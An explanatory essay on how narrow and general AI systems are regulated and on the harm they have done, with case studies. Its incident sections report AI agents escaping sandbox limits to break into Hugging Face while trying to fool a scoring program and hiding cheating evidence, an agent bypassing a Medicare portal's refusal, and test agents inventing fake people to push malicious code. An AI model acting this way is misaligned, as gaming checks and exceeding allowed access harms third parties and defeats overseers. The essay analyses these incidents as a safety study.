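A system can behave differently when tested even if it has no mind and a very narrow range of abilities. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist who studies simulated evolution, wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Before long, the population contained organisms that didn't reproduce in the test environment, where the inputs differed from the usual ones, but reproduced quickly everywhere else. His test had selected for organisms that could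 evade it. They were tiny programs, so they couldn't have meant to deceive him.

Some current models have learned enough about testing for this to be a practical concern. In OpenAI's November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts that further progress will make models more aware of evaluations and the main methods of auditing them less effective. This is a good reason to examine a model's internals as well as its answers.

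### What rules use instead

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses breadth to define a category of AI models, though it doesn't use the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI". It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its developer sells it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines add a rough threshold of 10^23 arithmetic operations in training for models that generate language or turn text into images or video. A model trained only to play chess would fall outside the definition even above that threshold, because it can do too few tasks.

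The Act has stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, needed about 6 × 10^23. That exceeds the Commission's rough threshold for general-purpose models but is only about a seventeenth of the systemic-risk threshold. A developer can argue that a model above the systemic-risk threshold doesn't pose such risk, and the Commission can add a model below it to the group.

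Computing power is easy to check, but it measures ability only indirectly. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power. A fixed limit would then miss some models it was meant to cover.

Another part of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including hiring, education, border control and critical infrastructure. The list covers a simple statistical model that decides who can get a loan, but not a superhuman Go program. It exempts systems that perform only a "narrow procedural task", such as sorting incoming documents into categories, provided that they don't profile people. So narrowness can count in a system's favour, but here it means having a narrow role in a decision. How a system works matters mainly for whether the law applies at all, since the Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written entirely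 by people. The fifty-line dam program would probably not count as AI, so other safety laws would have to cover it.

AI companies' own rules focus on particular abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High capability threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, for instance by restricting the use of its products in political campaigns.

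In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded that, "with the right tools and access", the model could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This criterion covers ability, autonomy and access, and a system could meet it with or without a mind. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework that contains this threshold, and that new monitoring was adding about 20% to its computing costs.

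One threshold in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy was a model's ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Research draws on many skills, so this threshold depended more on breadth than OpenAI's does, though only within one profession. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Pachocki suggests basing limits on prediction error, the quantity at the centre of the mimicry claim. Companies would agree to stop at certain levels of *perplexity* until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 2 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones.

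Pachocki reports the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on a collection of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

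If he is right, falling error is one of the best warnings of new abilities, so it is at least some evidence about risk. But his evidence comes from a handful of models from one company, and those models also became larger and received better training after pretraining. He acknowledges that reasoning in writing makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Two systems with the same perplexity could therefore pose very different dangers, even with the same access to the outside world.

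Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a comment from someone at METR that it is a much better basis for pacing development than computing power alone, because so much recent progress has come from using that power more efficiently. At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and letting models pass the first limit only if people can still monitor what they do. For now, the measure is hard to apply to other companies, because they use different test data and OpenAI's figures come from an internal collection of code on which competitors can't test their models.

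## What harm have narrow and general systems done so far?

Legal criteria and company thresholds are meant to anticipate harm, but some harm has already happened. In a few cases, investigators have published enough to show how much learning, breadth and autonomy the system had. One of the most expensive failures came from software that used no machine learning.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

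Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges kept trading on 212 small customer orders after filling them. It made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. It lost over $460 million.

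It began with an ordinary mistake by a technician, who copied new code to only seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders accidentally switched it on. Knight had since moved the code that controlled when this function stopped, and had never retested the function.

Nobody checked the technician's work. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the trading. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

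Knight's program did one job and followed rules that people had written. It was dangerous because it could spend the firm's money very quickly without anyone approving each trade. It also affected other investors, with prices moving by more than 10% in 37 stocks while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them. So hand-written logic isn't necessarily the safe part of a system, although this program had no way to resist when people stopped it.

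### A model that proposed toxic molecules

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in Nature Machine Intelligence on an experiment with a narrow learned system. Their company used a model to propose new drugs and predict how toxic each molecule would be, so that chemists could avoid the worst ones. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers had it look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 that met their criteria, including known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be more toxic than those weapons.

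Nobody made any of the molecules, so the harm is only potential. The toxicity figures were predictions, and some may have been wrong. The researchers also didn't show that anyone could make the new molecules. The model had no autonomy, since people chose its goal and it only produced a list of molecules. But the experiment shows that a narrow system can be useful for a very harmful purpose, because any model accurate enough to help chemists avoid toxic molecules could also help someone find them.

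### Do language models help beginners in a laboratory?

Turning a list of molecules into a weapon is hard, partly because laboratory work takes practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs help beginners with laboratory work. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to work on tasks that modelled the steps in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. A random half could use the web and the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The rest had only the web.

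Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). One more success in the LLM group would have given both groups five, so these numbers are not evidence that the models did harm or good.

The trial also can't rule out a moderate benefit from LLMs. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if LLMs doubled the odds of success.

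Other results were slightly more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined the tasks and estimated that LLMs make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

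This is good evidence that benchmark scores can exaggerate a danger. LLMs had outscored experts on written biology tests, yet they often gave beginners wrong answers about DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the trial tested models that are now more than a year old, with users who had four hours of training. It also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

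### The break-in at Hugging Face

Unlike the AI in the laboratory trial, which relied on a person to carry out every suggestion, an agent that works on computers can take actions itself. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a piece of test software and return a code as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

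OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. They later also gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems.

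METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked so they could fool it. OpenAI puts more emphasis on their attempts to look up answers. Neither found that the agents had set out to damage Hugging Face, and one of its employees told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The attack also did nothing for the agents' scores. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the codes they needed. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each code, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

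Investigators inferred these aims from the agents' actions and written reasoning. A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. Claude, for example, described carrying the 1 in a sum that it had worked out differently. The inference is more secure here because the written reasoning fits what hundreds of agents did over several days. Still, METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from METR's report.

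Some agents left after writing that the attack was unethical. Another wrote that it should not harm real systems, but went ahead with the attack after a different agent posted "GO" on the message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as METR's report, adds that agents tried to hide evidence of cheating from the scoring program but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

OpenAI's report also describes several human mistakes:

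- No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. METR says that some tasks were impossible by accident, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198.
- OpenAI had not applied the safeguards that it uses for customers. In later tests, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness could make the agents over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure.
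- Its system for monitoring the agents' written reasoning wasn't running on this test. It would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.
- A team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related failure in early July didn't know how significant this was.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. The agents' behaviour came from their training as well as from human error. OpenAI found that one model had probed forbidden parts of its surroundings more and more often during training, and that the training had reinforced this.

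### A question about spending on medicine

The Hugging Face agents were taking part in a hacking test, but a month earlier another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website while doing ordinary research. It had been asked to find figures on public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, refused it some of the information. The agent got around the restriction, opened files that weren't public and wrote files to an internal server.

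The damage seems to have been small. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the portal holds no individual medical records. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". Much of the technical detail is still unpublished. The Australian government was looking into whether the agents had affected three other agencies.

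The break-in happened on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past behaviour, and told the Australian authorities on 10 September in a message to a public mailbox. The government hadn't noticed the break-in during those 84 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages show further delays in Canberra.

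### Fake identities in a British test

In July, AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 such actions, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

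Nine of the ten runs that went wrong involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, about one in five of its 43 runs. The other was one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. These rates are hard to interpret because the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete their task, and that the deception was a by-product. It also described its own mistakes. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, but had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI can't yet say when the agents' reasoning treated the people they contacted as real and when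 as part of a fictional test.

### Did breadth add new kinds of harm?

| Case | Had the system learned? | How broad was it? | What did it do without a person's approval? | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | No | One task | Sent millions of orders | Loss of over $460 million |
| Drug-discovery model | Yes | One small family of tasks | Nothing outside the computer | No harm |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Many tasks | Broke into several companies' systems | Exposed credentials and some private data |
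| Medicare portal | Yes | Many tasks | Broke into a government portal | Exposed non-public statistics and file names |
| AISI's test | Yes | Many tasks | Tried to deceive people and spread malicious code | No harm found |

Breaking into computers is an old kind of harm. In 1988 the Morris worm, a short hand-written program, spread to thousands of machines without anyone directing it, using only the methods of entry its author had written into it. The agent in the Medicare case entered the portal without being asked to or told how. A conventional program for collecting statistics would have reported an error when the portal refused access. The agent could go further because the same model that looks up figures can also look for weaknesses in a website.

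Breadth did add to the risk, because an agent with a harmless task can cause harm of a completely different kind, which makes it hard to decide in advance what precautions a task needs. The attempt on the software project also required the agent to write code, research the people in charge and argue with one of them in English.

Breadth alone wasn't enough, however. The models in the laboratory trial could also do many things, but they only answered questions, and people had to do the rest. The 2026 incidents involved agents that could act on their own, kept going for a long time and were connected to the outside world. An agent that was good only at hacking might have done much of the technical work at Hugging Face, but it's harder to see how 1,200 such agents could have divided up the work without a shared language.

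### Would "it only predicts text" have forecast any of this?

The description doesn't apply to Knight Capital's program, which neither learned nor predicted anything. It doesn't fit the drug-discovery model very well either, but a more exact description of that model would have been a useful warning. Someone who knew that the model predicted toxicity could have foreseen that it would help a person who wanted toxic molecules.

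The agents' models did learn to predict text, but that is consistent with almost any behaviour, as it was with the Bing chatbot's declaration of love. Their training data presumably included people who give up or ask for help, as well as hackers.

The mimicry claim leaves out learning from reward, which was the part of training most relevant to these incidents and is a better basis for predicting them. Researchers have known for years that a system may learn to cheat if training rewards success by whatever method works. OpenAI's report describes a game-playing agent from about a decade ago that was supposed to win a boat race but instead went round collecting the same targets for points. Anyone who knew that the Hugging Face agents had learned from reward, that many of their tasks were impossible and that nobody was monitoring them had good reason to expect cheating, though probably not on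 that scale.

The agents misunderstood how the scoring program worked and spent days on an attack that couldn't help them. Sceptics can fairly take this as a sign that the agents weren't very clever, but the mistake made the incident worse for Hugging Face, because agents that already had the right answer kept going.

### The limits of five cases

These cases show that certain kinds of harm can happen, but not how often. Companies run enormous numbers of agents, and nobody has published a count of how many cause trouble. AISI gives a total number of runs, but those runs had filters off and open internet access, which made them unlike ordinary use.

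The cases are also not a random sample, since they are striking and well documented. The 2026 incidents became public partly because the organisations responsible chose to disclose them. Striking cases can make harm seem more common than it is. But the Medicare breach went unnoticed for 54 days, until OpenAI looked for it, so there may be other incidents that nobody has found.

Five cases also cannot show whether general systems do more harm than narrow ones. Narrow software has been in use for decades, and a fair comparison must include everything from faulty medical equipment to biased hiring programs, as well as the good each kind of system does. General agents have had much less time to cause losses as large as Knight's.

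None of the five incidents ended in catastrophe, but that shouldn't be reassuring either, because five incidents are too few to rule out even a very high risk. If each incident had an independent probability *p* of becoming a catastrophe, the chance of five without one would be (1 − *p*)^5, which is still about 5% when *p* is 45%.

Finally, the systems differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. The Hugging Face agents were broader than Knight's program, but they also had different access, a different goal and different people watching them. Separating these factors requires changing one at a time while keeping the model the same. OpenAI's later tests with ChatGPT's instructions and harness came close to this, and the results differed more than a hundredfold with the same model parameters.
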